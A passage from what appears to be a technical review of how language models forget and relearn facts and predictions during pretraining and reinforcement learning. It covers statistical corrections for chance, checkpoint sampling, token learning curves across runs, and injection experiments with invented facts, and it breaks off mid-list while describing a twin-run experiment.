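Chance could still explain the losses even if none of the correct answers were guesses. A model whose ability never changes might always solve 20.5% of the OlympiadBench problems, never solve 41.2%, and solve each of the remaining 38.3% half the time. Over eight checkpoints, it would have a final accuracy of 39.7%, an ever-correct rate of 58.7% and a transiently correct share of 19.0%, the same as Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B's ability did change, since it scored only 22.1% before fine-tuning. But we can't tell from these totals alone whether it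 lost the ability to solve some problems or was unreliable on them throughout.

The changes between checkpoints also look much like unreliability. Li and colleagues found that up to 32.3% of OlympiadBench problems went from right to wrong at least once during reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-7B. At the end, 19.0% of the problems were wrong after having been right earlier, so about 13% had been lost at some point but were right again. The imaginary model would have lost 37% at some point and recovered almost half of them.

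### Subtracting the lucky guesses

Harmon and colleagues correct for guessing when they compare a model before and after further training. They assume that the model either knows an answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. With accuracy *a*, a share (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of all questions must then be lucky guesses, because a guess is right once for every *k* − 1 times it is wrong. The losses expected from chance are:

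chance losses = (1 − *a* before)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a* after)

They subtract this from the observed losses and set any negative result to zero. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 0.067 × 0.3, or 2% of questions, and an observed loss of 10% becomes 8%. (The paper puts the corrected figure at about 6%, which does not follow from its own formula.)

Li and colleagues also compared 13 released reasoning models with the models they were built from. On average, the fine-tuned model got 14.8% of all GPQA questions wrong that the original model had answered correctly. Subtracting the losses expected by chance for each model leaves an average of 2.3%.

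Even that may be too high. The formula assumes that a question the model guessed at before training is no harder than any other question afterwards, but the model is probably still guessing at it, and a new guess is wrong three times in four. If the models had learned none of the answers they were guessing at, chance alone would have produced average losses of about 16%, more than Li and colleagues observed. Some of the 13 models clearly learned new answers, so the true figure for chance lies between the two estimates.

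The correction is less useful for open questions. These have so many possible answers that the expected losses from guessing are close to zero, and subtracting them changes little. The formula still doesn't account for facts the model knows only unreliably, which fall between knowing and guessing.

### Drawing answers from several checkpoints

Li and colleagues make a better argument against noise with a second experiment, which tests a method they call *Temporal Sampling*. The method takes answers in turn from several recent checkpoints instead of drawing them all from the final one. The researchers measured *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is right. For 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, using eight checkpoints instead of one raised *pass@k* by more than 19 percentage points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 13 on AMC 2023 and 4 on AIME 2025.

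Random variation around a constant ability would not produce this 19-point gain. If a problem has the same success rate *r* at every checkpoint, the probability of at least one success in 64 draws is 1 − (1 − *r*)^64, however the draws are divided among checkpoints. The mixture can beat the final checkpoint on a problem only if the success rate was higher at some earlier checkpoint. If the gain is real, the model became less likely to solve some of the problems.

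The sample is small, however. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems, and the gain on AIME 2025 is about one. If six problems improved and none got worse, the chance of a split that uneven would be about 3%, the same as six flips of a fair coin all landing the same way. If eight improved and two got worse, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 11%. These results all come from a single training run. Li and colleagues left AIME 2024 and AMC out of their comparison of the 13 released models because there were too few questions.

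The gain may also reflect the variety of a model's answers more than lost ability. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate those answers on a few solutions, which helps when the model has one attempt but hurts when it has 64. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning for 20 epochs and tested it on two sets of difficult problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, the share of problems it solved in one attempt barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved in at least one of 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

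An earlier checkpoint could therefore solve a problem that the final checkpoint never solves, even if the earlier one succeeds only once in 20 attempts. Eight draws from it would include a correct answer about a third of the time. In this case the model has lost only an occasional success, because its usual answer was wrong all along. A fairer comparison would draw all 64 answers from each earlier checkpoint. If one of them did as well as the mixture, the advantage would come from that checkpoint's wider range of answers rather than from combining different stages of training.

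Two other results are harder to explain by rare successes. When Li and colleagues took the most frequent of the 64 answers, eight checkpoints again beat one, by more than 8 points on AIME 2024 and 7 on each of the other two sets. A solution that appears only once or twice in 64 draws can't win a vote. But voting also benefits from combining checkpoints that make different mistakes, even if none is better than the final one. Three checkpoints from one run also beat a mixture of the final checkpoint and two unrelated models, by 4 to 9 points. This suggests that variety isn't the whole explanation, although the unrelated models may have been worse at the problems.

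### Measuring a success rate instead of one answer

Sampling many answers to the same problem gives a success rate instead of a single right or wrong result, and a change in that rate can be tested statistically. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, sampled 160 answers per problem at each checkpoint of their reinforcement-learning runs. They generalised the transiently correct share to *unrecovered loss*, which is a problem's best success rate at any checkpoint minus its current rate, averaged over problems.

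If calculated directly, this measure would show losses even where none occurred. Suppose a problem has a constant success rate of 50% at eight checkpoints. With 160 answers at each checkpoint, the estimates are typically off by about four points, and the highest of the eight is on average between five and six points too high. Comparing that estimate with the one from the last checkpoint would show a loss of the same size on average.

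To avoid this, Shen and colleagues randomly split the 160 answers into two halves. They use one half to choose the best checkpoint and the other to measure its success rate, then swap the halves and average the results. If a checkpoint looked best in one half through luck, that luck does not raise its measured rate in the other. The expected result is never higher than the true loss, so any bias is toward underestimating it.

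After the correction, standard reinforcement learning still left an unrecovered loss of 5.7 to 17.5 percentage points in seven of eight combinations of model and task. The largest loss was for Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, where the average success rate ended at 34.4% but would have been 51.9% if every problem had kept its best rate. In the eighth combination, the task was an arithmetic puzzle on which the model stopped learning early, and the loss was 0.2 points.

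A controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from reinforcement learning, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order led to a larger unrecovered loss in all six settings, for example 12.4 points versus 4.3 for a Llama model on programming tasks. Sampling noise would affect both versions alike, so the loss is partly real. However, these experiments tested reasoning during fine-tuning and provide no direct evidence about facts in pretraining.

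The team also tested individual changes. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they pooled the right answers and calculated how unevenly chance would split them between the two checkpoints if the success rate had stayed the same. They counted a change only if it was larger than 95% of the changes chance would produce. For a problem with a success rate near 50%, the change must exceed 11 percentage points with 160 sampled answers per checkpoint, and 50 points with eight. With one answer per checkpoint, no change can pass the test.

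Repeated sampling loses much of its value if researchers reduce the result to a yes or no. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) counts a problem as mastered only when all sampled answers are right. A problem with a constant success rate of 95% meets that standard in 44% of sets of 16 answers, so it would go from mastered to not mastered between two checkpoints about a quarter of the time. The paper also tracks the success rate itself, which is more informative. If a mastered problem drops to 12 right answers out of 16, the model has probably become less reliable on it, because a 95% success rate would produce a score that low less than 1% of the time.

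### Checks that suit facts

The Olmo 3 counts come from top answers to open questions, so neither sampling nor blind guessing can explain many of the losses. The remaining source of false losses is near ties, where the margin is close to zero.

Requiring a right answer at several successive checkpoints removes many lucky guesses. If a model guesses independently among four options at each of eight checkpoints, the share of questions that look lost falls from 65% to about 5% when a question counts as learned only after three right answers in a row. The rule is weaker when checkpoints resemble each other, because a lucky answer then tends to persist. If the model keeps its previous answer half the time, the share falls only from 46% to 15%. Spacing checkpoints further apart makes the rule more useful but misses facts the model knew only briefly.

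The order of right and wrong answers also helps distinguish lasting loss from chance. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers, records whether the model classified each picture correctly at every epoch. It notes that a decay curve can describe an item that fades but not one that the model forgets and later relearns. If eight answers were decided by coin flips, they would form a run of right answers followed only by wrong ones less than 3% of the time, so many records of that kind would suggest lasting loss. Agreement between separate training runs would also suggest it. Toneva and colleagues found that the number of times a network forgot each picture had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs.

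Asking the same question in several wordings can separate a lost fact from a lost response to one prompt, but the result depends on the scoring rule. If a model has an independent 5% chance of guessing the answer to each of five wordings, accepting any one right answer raises its chance of passing by luck to 23%, while requiring at least three lowers it to about 0.1%. If a model answers most of the wordings correctly and later fails all of them, that is much stronger evidence of loss than a single changed answer.

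Log-probabilities give the most direct check on near ties. If the log-probability margin between the correct answer and its strongest competitor moves from +0.05 to −0.05, the model's answer changes, but the next few batches may change it again. If the margin moves from +3 to −3, the correct answer has gone from about 20 times as probable as its strongest competitor to about a twentieth as probable. Whether a change is large depends on how much the margin normally varies between neighbouring checkpoints, so researchers need its whole history, not just the two values on either side of the flip.

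An item can flip often without staying near a tie. In the image networks that Toneva and colleagues studied, the pictures that a network forgot most often tended to have the most negative margins when it got them wrong (a rank correlation of −0.74), so the network was moving well past the tie on those pictures. Measuring margins on facts in the same way would show how many of the Olmo 3 losses are near ties.

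## Learning curves of single tokens across repeated runs

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) compares five training runs of the same model on a million test tokens. If chance alone decided which predictions a model loses during training, the lost predictions would differ between runs. The tokens come from ordinary web text, so most of them are not facts, but the results show whether forgetting in pretraining follows a pattern.

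### Total rise as a measure of forgetting

The models have 124 million parameters and follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each run started from different random weights and used the same 5.1 billion tokens of English text in a different order. A run took a million steps and processed 33 billion tokens, or about 6.4 passes through the text. The researchers saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart by the end.

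The researchers took 100,000 sequences that the models had not trained on and recorded the surprisal of ten tokens in each. They measured surprisal in bits, so each extra bit means the model gave the token half the probability. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has a surprisal of 15.6 bits. They then fitted a smooth curve to each token's 222 values, which removes brief spikes.

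A token's *forgettability* is the total rise along this smooth curve. For every peak, it adds the difference between the peak and the low point before it. Here is an invented curve, reduced to its turning points:

| | Start | First low | Peak | Second low | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprisal (bits) | 15.6 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Probability | 1/50,000 | 1/64 | 1/512 | 1/16 | 1/32 |

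forgettability = (9 − 6) + (5 − 4) = 4 bits

The token scores 4 bits even though the model ends up predicting it better than it did at the first low. Forgettability therefore measures how much a prediction worsened during training, including any worsening that was later reversed.

Forgettability also differs from a count of wrong answers. In the invented example about Australia's capital, the probability of "Canberra" rises at every checkpoint, so its forgettability is zero, even though "Sydney" overtakes it. A token whose probability falls from 1/64 to 1/512 has a forgettability of 3 bits, but it was probably never the model's top answer.

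### The same tokens in every run

Forgettability had an average correlation of 0.79 between runs, but this alone doesn't rule out chance. Some tokens might have unsteady predictions, which would give them a high total rise in every run but at different times. Similarly, borderline questions in the chance model flip often in any run.

The shapes of the curves are better evidence. For a typical token, the curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve from another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Closeness depends on a curve's overall height as well as its rises, so a close match does not prove that every rise recurs. But in the examples Chang and colleagues plot, the peaks and dips occur at similar steps in all five runs.

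Each run saw the text in a different order, so recent batches can't explain a rise that occurs at the same step in every run. The mix of text also stayed the same throughout training. The researchers conclude that the model's state must explain such changes, and that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others.

Smaller fluctuations are less repeatable. The variability of a token's surprisal over the last quarter of training correlated at only 0.65 between runs. Chance therefore probably plays a larger part in flips between neighbouring late checkpoints than in long rises.

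### Which tokens a model forgets

The researchers added six features one at a time to a linear regression to find out what makes a token forgettable. The last column gives the share of the variation in forgettability that each feature explained beyond the features above it.

| Feature | Effect on forgettability | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of the token | Lower for common tokens | 8.3% |
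| Probability given the previous four tokens | Lower for likely tokens | 14.9% |
| Length of the preceding text | Higher for long texts | 0.2% |
| Frequency of the words in that text | Lower for common words | 1.0% |
| Variety of contexts the token appears in | Higher for varied contexts | 0.1% |
| Part of speech and position in the word | Mixed | 2.8% |

How well a token fits the few words before it matters more than how common it is. "Francisco" is fairly rare but easy to predict after "San", so these results suggest that a model should seldom forget it there.

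Together, the features explain only 27% of the variation in how forgettable tokens are, and random differences between runs can't account for most of the rest. The regression predicted each token's average over five runs, and a correlation of 0.79 between single runs implies that about 95% of the variation in such averages is repeatable.

Proper nouns scored higher for forgetting than verbs, and word fragments scored higher than whole words. The answers to factual questions are often rare names that span multiple tokens, so they have several features associated with forgetting.

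### From short word patterns to longer ones

Chang and colleagues describe early training as stages in which the model imitates longer and longer word patterns, or *n-grams*, which are sequences of *n* words or tokens. An n-gram model predicts the last token in a sequence from those before it, using counts from a corpus. A 1-gram model uses only each token's overall frequency, while a 5-gram model uses the previous four tokens.

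The trained models' predictions were most similar to those of a 1-gram model around step 1,000, then to those of 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models in turn. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens the trained models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, 86.5% of their sample texts contained the phrase "of the first".

A prediction that works at one stage can fail at the next. One of the paper's examples of high forgettability comes from an advertisement for fastlane, a tool for releasing mobile apps. After "fastlane handles tedious tasks so fast", the next token is "lane", because the second "fast" begins the name again. The paper does not explain the rises in this token's curve, but the stages may account for them. "Lane" is a reasonable guess when the model uses only the word "fast", but a full stop looks more likely once it uses "tasks so fast". The model can then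 learn to predict "lane" again only by connecting "fast" with the name earlier in the text.

Larger models go through the same stages. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared n-gram models with 1,418 checkpoints from models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two architectures other than the transformer. As the models' predictions became more like those of longer n-grams, they became less like those of shorter ones, and this drop was greater in larger models. The explanation requires this, but neither study checked whether the surprisal of particular tokens rose when the model changed stages.

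Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, traced one temporary failure to its cause inside the model. They used Pythia, a family of openly released research models, and prompts that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives a drink to. The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names near 50% of the time at first, 32% at step 2,000, and close to 100% later. Its average loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period. Nine further runs, with different starting weights or data order, also all fell below 50%.

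The model learned to copy the repeated name before it learned to suppress it. In the finished model, one attention head does much of the suppressing, and it directs 93% of its attention from the end of the prompt to the second "John". At the low point, it directed less than 1% there. Putting the finished head's weights into the step-2,000 model raised accuracy from 32% to 69%.

This is a skill rather than a fact, and the model had no knowledge to lose because it had only been guessing before the drop. But the experiment shows how a model can get worse at the same prediction in run after run because one part of a mechanism develops before another. It also resembles cases in which a more common pattern temporarily overrides a learned rule.

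### Lost for good or relearned

Chang and colleagues found 269 tokens that were in the top 5% for forgettability but the bottom 5% for final surprisal, meaning that the models predicted them well at the end of training. For 92% of these tokens, surprisal suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits and later fell again, so their probability dropped to less than a fifth of its earlier value and then recovered.

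The 92% shows that these tokens' high forgettability scores usually include one large loss rather than only many small ones. It is not evidence that most losses are temporary, because the researchers selected the tokens for their low final surprisal, so any large rise almost had to reverse. The number of these tokens is more informative about recovery. If forgettability and final surprisal were unrelated, about 2,500 of the million tokens would be in both groups, nearly ten times the actual number. Complete recovery is therefore uncommon among the most forgettable tokens, although many others may recover in part.

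A token can end training with high surprisal without the model ever having learned it. The researchers looked at 122 tokens that were very unlikely given the four before them and that seemed, by their measure, to have been learned very early. For most of these tokens, surprisal reached its lowest point within the first 1,000 steps and then rose by more than 2.5 bits. But predictions for 96% of them were never more than 5% better than random guessing, so there was hardly anything to forget.

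Whether a loss looks permanent also depends on when training stops. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed about 100,000 tokens from books through the training of OPT, a family of Meta models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. They measured each token's *perplexity*, which is one divided by the probability the model gives that token. They counted a token as forgotten if a straight line fitted to its perplexity over training had a statistically significant upward slope.

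On the tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model was forgetting after the first tenth of its training, the perplexity of larger models first rose and then fell. A researcher with only the smaller model would have concluded that these predictions were lost for good, but larger models trained on the same data eventually recovered them. The tokens that the 175-billion-parameter model was forgetting were mostly still improving in smaller models, though in the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models they began to get worse near the end of training.

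Xia and colleagues could not determine what these tokens have in common, and neither part of speech nor position in the text distinguished them. Their method also excludes about 40% of tokens, including those whose perplexity fluctuated too much to fit a trend, so it probably misses many that a model lost and relearned within one run.

A lasting rise in loss can even be an improvement. The same team generated text to which the smallest OPT model assigned a higher probability than a much larger one did. The text was grammatical but often made little sense. During training, the probability that the 1.3-billion-parameter model assigned to it rose and then fell, as it should. Chang and colleagues likewise point out that a model can describe language better overall while assigning less probability to the word a particular writer happened to use. This explanation applies less well to a factual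 question with one right answer.

### Similar curves, different answers

Two runs can have similar learning curves and still answer many questions differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs for each of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy hardly differed between runs of the same model size, except for two 410-million-parameter runs that became unstable.

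Cohen's kappa measures how well two runs agree on individual answers, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, kappa between runs was about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. If answers are evenly spread over four options, two runs agree by chance on 25% of questions, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. More than a third of the answers therefore depended on the starting weights and the order of the data.

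At step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, a model's answers had an agreement of about 0.5 with its own final answers, roughly the same as the agreement between the final answers of two different runs. Agreement with its final answers then rose until the end of training.

These results don't contradict the close match between learning curves. Most tokens in ordinary text are easier to predict than the answers to science questions, and answers with small margins flip easily. Predictions of rare words also vary more between runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full predictions of five runs of each Pythia model they studied. On rare tokens, the runs ended up further apart than they had been before training. Runs of the larger models grew more alike again late in training, but runs of the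 smallest did not.

A rare fact may be about equally prone to being forgotten in every run, but whether the model answers correctly at the last checkpoint is partly luck.

### From a small model to current ones

Olmo 3 7B has about 56 times as many parameters as Chang and colleagues' models and trained on about 180 times as many tokens. The small models also made several passes over their training text, which can lead a model to memorise that text and get worse at predicting new text. The test text was new to them, so some of the late rises may come from this repetition. If so, a model that sees most of its text once would have fewer late rises.

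The repeatable timing extends to a larger model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and found that a token's surprisal typically falls in one sharp drop. In the examples they plot, the drop comes at nearly the same point in three separate runs. They allowed their fitted curves to rise as well as fall but do not report how many rose. Each fitted curve has only one step, so it can't describe a token that the model learned, lost and relearned.

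The n-gram stages are less likely to explain losses late in a long run. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia models began to move away from simple word frequencies at step 256 and that the sharpest changes were over by step 2,000, after about four billion tokens. The first Olmo 3 7B checkpoint in the pairwise counts comes after 2.37 trillion tokens.

Another explanation can apply throughout training. In *zero-sum learning*, as Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, call it, changes to the weights that improve the prediction of some tokens make others worse. They measure how far the changes in loss (surprisal, averaged over tokens for the whole model) cancel out:

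cancellation = 1 − |sum of all changes| / sum of their sizes

Cancellation measures how much rises in some tokens' loss offset falls in others'. If one token's loss falls by 1.0 and another's rises by 0.9, the net change is 0.1 in size and the absolute changes total 1.9, so cancellation is 1 − 0.1/1.9, or about 0.95. In models with between 14 and 472 million parameters, cancellation rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 roughly 5,000 steps into training, around when average loss began to fall much more slowly. This means that rises in loss went from undoing a third of the improvement on other tokens to undoing about nine-tenths of it.

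The measure includes random fluctuations, and it falls when the two checkpoints are further apart, so not all of this is lasting loss. Mircea and colleagues also found that larger models kept improving faster after the slowdown. The loss curves of the older OLMo 1B and 7B models slow down similarly, but the researchers did not measure cancellation in them.

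## Facts inserted at a known step and how fast they fade

Counts from released checkpoints show that a model stopped giving a right answer, but not why. They usually don't show when or how often the training text stated the fact, or what the model would have answered without those statements. In an injection experiment, researchers insert the text themselves, so they know when and how often the model saw it. If the model can't have seen the text before, the experiment also gives evidence about what it would have answered without it. If the text's probability jumps right after each exposure, the exposure almost certainly caused the jump, and later measurements show how much of it lasts.

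Early experiments of this kind used random strings. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), researchers added such strings to the training data and later removed them. In one run, the strings became about 330 times harder to guess within 10,000 steps of being removed. But random strings have no meaning, so these experiments can't test whether a model can use a new fact in a sentence it hasn't seen.

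### Invented facts in OLMo

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues used invented facts instead. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars under a prime minister called Zorgon. They then resumed training older OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The rest of the training data was ordinary OLMo data that none of the checkpoints had seen. The Allen Institute for AI notes in *Studying how models learn* (2025) that such a test requires knowing exactly what data the model trains on and when.

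Each passage followed one of three schedules, with 40 passages per schedule:

- *Duplicate*: the model saw the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart.
- *Paraphrase*: the model saw the passage ten times at the same spacing, but in different words each time.
- *Once*: the model saw the passage a single time.

Training then continued for another 1,500 steps without the passages.

The researchers wrote 15 test sentences, or probes, for each passage and tracked the log-probability the model assigned to each sentence's ending. Five were *memorization* probes, copied from the passage. In one, the ending "Zorgon's leadership" follows the words "underwent significant political reform under". Five were *rewording* probes, which state the same fact in other words. Five were *composition* probes, which require the model to combine several sentences of the passage.

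The log-probability of the endings jumped after each exposure and then fell as the model trained on other text. It peaked a few steps after the exposure because the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) averages over recent batches. When exposures were 100 steps apart, each one came before the previous gain had disappeared, so the gains built up. The first exposure produced the largest jump.

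Gains were largest on memorization probes and smallest on composition probes. Duplicate passages produced bigger gains than paraphrased ones on all three kinds of probe, but those gains faded faster. By step 2,000, the duplicate and paraphrase schedules had reached similar levels.

The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model, even when both used the same learning rate. However, a checkpoint that had processed 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from a new passage than one that had processed 170 billion. The researchers therefore suggest that longer training helps mainly by showing the model more facts and showing them more often.

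### How much of the gain remains

The researchers measure fading with *retainability*. Let ℓ(before) be the log-probability of a probe's ending just before the first exposure, ℓ(peak) its highest value just after the last exposure, and ℓ(*t*) its value *t* steps after that peak.

retainability(*t*) = (ℓ(*t*) − ℓ(before)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before))

Averaged over probes, retainability falls in roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens since the peak:

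retainability ≈ *a* × (*b* − log₁₀ tokens)

Here *a* is the *decay constant*, the share of the gain lost with every tenfold increase in tokens, and *b* is the point where the line reaches zero.

For duplicate passages and memorization probes, the 1B model at 500 billion tokens has a decay constant of 0.24 and a zero point of 10.60. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, but only base 10 makes sense. With natural logarithms, the gain would vanish after about 40,000 tokens, a hundredth of a batch, whereas with base 10 it vanishes after 10^10.60, or about 40 billion tokens. Retainability must also start at 100%, and base 10 puts it close to that, at 95%, one batch after the peak.

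| Steps since the peak | Tokens since the peak | Share of the gain remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.2 million | 95% |
| 10 | 42 million | 71% |
| 100 | 420 million | 47% |
| 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 23% |
| 1,500 | 6.3 billion | 19% |
| 9,500 | 40 billion | 0% |

Half of the gain in log-probability disappears within about 80 steps, but the last quarter takes more than 8,000 steps to disappear. If ten exposures raise the log-probability of an answer by 2.0, its probability rises from 1% to 7.4%. After 4 billion tokens, about a quarter of the log-probability gain remains, and the probability is down to 1.6%.

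The last row of the table is an extrapolation, because the researchers stopped measuring after 1,500 steps. For the 7B model, the extrapolated lines reach zero between 72 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens, which is 12 to 180 times as far as the measurements go.

The preprint calls the relationship a power law, but a power law is straight only when both axes are logarithmic, and it never reaches zero. The conference version's abstract drops the term. A straight line fits the measured range well, but if the real curve flattens beyond it, some of the gain could last indefinitely.

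### What changes the rate of fading

The next table gives results for the 7B model at 500 billion tokens. Each cell shows the decay constant, followed by the number of tokens at which the line reaches zero. A normal batch has 2,048 rows of text and a small one has 128.

| Probe | Duplicate, normal batch | Paraphrase, normal batch | Duplicate, small batch | Paraphrase, small batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
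| Memorization | 0.25 / 105 billion | 0.21 / 234 billion | 0.31 / 2.8 billion | 0.31 / 2.8 billion |
| Rewording | 0.25 / 95 billion | 0.23 / 87 billion | 0.29 / 3.1 billion | 0.32 / 2.5 billion |
| Composition | 0.20 / 209 billion | 0.15 / 759 billion | 0.26 / 3.0 billion | 0.26 / 1.9 billion |

Chang, Park and colleagues conclude that models forget duplicated text faster, and they offer this as one reason removing duplicates from a training corpus improves models. Their evidence is mixed. With normal batches, paraphrased passages had a lower decay constant than duplicated ones in seven of nine comparisons across the three 7B checkpoints. With small batches, the table shows no consistent difference, and in the 1B model at 500 billion tokens the paraphrased passages faded slightly faster on two of the three kinds of probe. The duplication and paraphrase schedules also used different passages.

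Batch size has a much clearer effect. With small batches, the gain on duplicate passages and memorization probes reaches zero about 37 times sooner, counted in tokens. Most of this difference arises because small batches mean more updates per token. Counted in updates, the gain reaches zero only a little more than twice as fast, after about 11,000 updates compared with about 25,000 in the normal run. Tokens are still the better unit for a rare fact, because its frequency in the corpus determines how many tokens separate two mentions. However, each exposure also produces a larger initial gain with small batches.

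In the duplicate schedule, gains faded more slowly at the latest 7B checkpoint, where the decay constant for memorization was 0.20, compared with 0.26 at the earliest. The learning rate had also fallen by almost two thirds between those checkpoints. When the researchers gave all three checkpoints the same constant learning rate, with small batches, the latest one's advantage disappeared.

In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo checkpoints on biomedical abstracts and a version of the same invented passages, showing each passage ten times. Checkpoints from later in pretraining ended with a smaller gain on the passages and lost more of their existing performance on six general tests.

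The two results are compatible. Kim and colleagues measured the gain after training had ended, so their figure combines the size of the jumps with the fading that followed. They also moved the models to a new kind of text and mainly used a learning rate of 0.0004, four times the rate the 7B model had reached by 1.5 trillion tokens.

They suggest that the decline happens because a smaller set of units accounts for most of the activity in the feed-forward networks as pretraining goes on, so new text keeps overwriting the same weights. To test this, they strengthened the less active half of the units in the final checkpoint. The model then learned more of the new facts and forgot less, though it still did worse than a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining.

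### Why a rare fact may never build up

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, showed that a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many training documents mention the things the question is about. Fading may explain why. If a fact comes up again before its last gain has faded, the gains add up until the fact becomes the model's top answer; otherwise, each exposure starts from nothing. Chang, Park and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact the *learnability threshold*.

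A simple model shows what this implies. Assume that every exposure adds the same gain, that gains add up, and that each one fades along the line for the 1B model, reaching zero after 40 billion tokens. Only exposures within the last 40 billion tokens then count, so the total stops growing once training has run for that long. Just before the next exposure, the total is:

- about 10 times the gain from one exposure if the fact recurs every 400 million tokens
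- about 0.8 times that gain if it recurs every 4 billion tokens
- zero if it recurs every 40 billion tokens

More exposures at the same frequency can't raise these ceilings. But the ceiling falls gradually as a fact becomes rarer, so there is no single cutoff. If a fact needs five exposures' worth of gain to overtake its strongest competitor, it must recur about every 800 million tokens, far more often than once in 40 billion.

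*Learning Under Forgetting* (Gao, Zhang and Sun, 2026) also derives a gradual threshold, but assumes that a pattern loses a fixed share *d* of its strength at every step. If exposures restore an average share *s* of the missing strength, the strength settles at *s*/(*s* + *d*) of its maximum. This is 91% when *s* is ten times *d*, 50% when they are equal, and 9% when *s* is a tenth of *d*.

Chang, Park and colleagues did not test the threshold. They always spaced exposures 100 steps apart, or about 420 million tokens, and did not check whether any invented fact became the model's top answer. They caution that the real threshold may differ from the point where their lines reach zero, and that it probably varies with the type of fact and the amount of related text.

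Lu and Zhang (2026) varied frequency directly in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, a study of low-precision arithmetic. They mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of web text and showed each biography between 1 and 256 times. Their model, with about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose gradually, from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. But all the runs had the same length, so facts with more exposures also had shorter gaps between them, and the results don't show which of the two mattered.

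Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, come closer to separating them. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mixture that was one-fifth invented biographies, and it learned almost none of them. They then trained for 16 times as long on the same mixture. Each biography now appeared about 3,000 times, or once every 170 million tokens, but accuracy stayed near zero, so the number of exposures alone is not enough.

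This fits the prediction that longer training doesn't help below a certain frequency, but Gu and colleagues attribute it to limited capacity rather than fading. They argue that a small model lowers its total loss most by using its capacity for patterns in web text, and that it learns a fact only if the fact appears often enough. If so, the required frequency should fall as models grow, which they confirmed.

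One of their results fits the capacity account better. When they kept only 56% of the biographies in a larger model's mixture, so that each one appeared more often, accuracy over the full set rose from near zero to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy stayed near zero. Each biography then appeared only 10% less often than with 56%, which would lower the ceiling by about 10% under the simple fading model. Both explanations could be right, since a model with little spare capacity may also overwrite new facts sooner. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test the model on the biographies right after each exposure and see whether a gain appears and then fades.

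In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) adjusted how often invented facts appeared while a 1.5-billion-parameter model was training. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured the probability that the model gave to the facts, then changed their frequency so that this probability followed a planned path. By the end of the 210-billion-token run, the probability was 0.05, compared with a target of 0.08. Repeating a fact often enough can therefore keep it from fading, though the model answered only 25% of related questions correctly.

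Gottesman and colleagues found that how often a fact appeared in ordinary training data did not by itself determine whether their model learned or forgot it. They suggest that when the fact first appears and which names are used for its subject also matter.

### One changed row in an otherwise identical run

Chang, Park and colleagues compared a model with its own earlier state. A stricter test compares it with a copy trained without the passage. Speck and Shepard (2026) ran this test in *Learned, Then Lost*, using 32 complete training runs of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Each run took 9,536 steps and processed 2.5 billion tokens of web text.

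They used eight random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, and trained four models from each seed. One of the four, the *twin*, saw only ordinary text. In each of the other three, the researchers replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200. The new row contained a 194-token passage, which differed between the three:

- a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in as the Beatles' drummer
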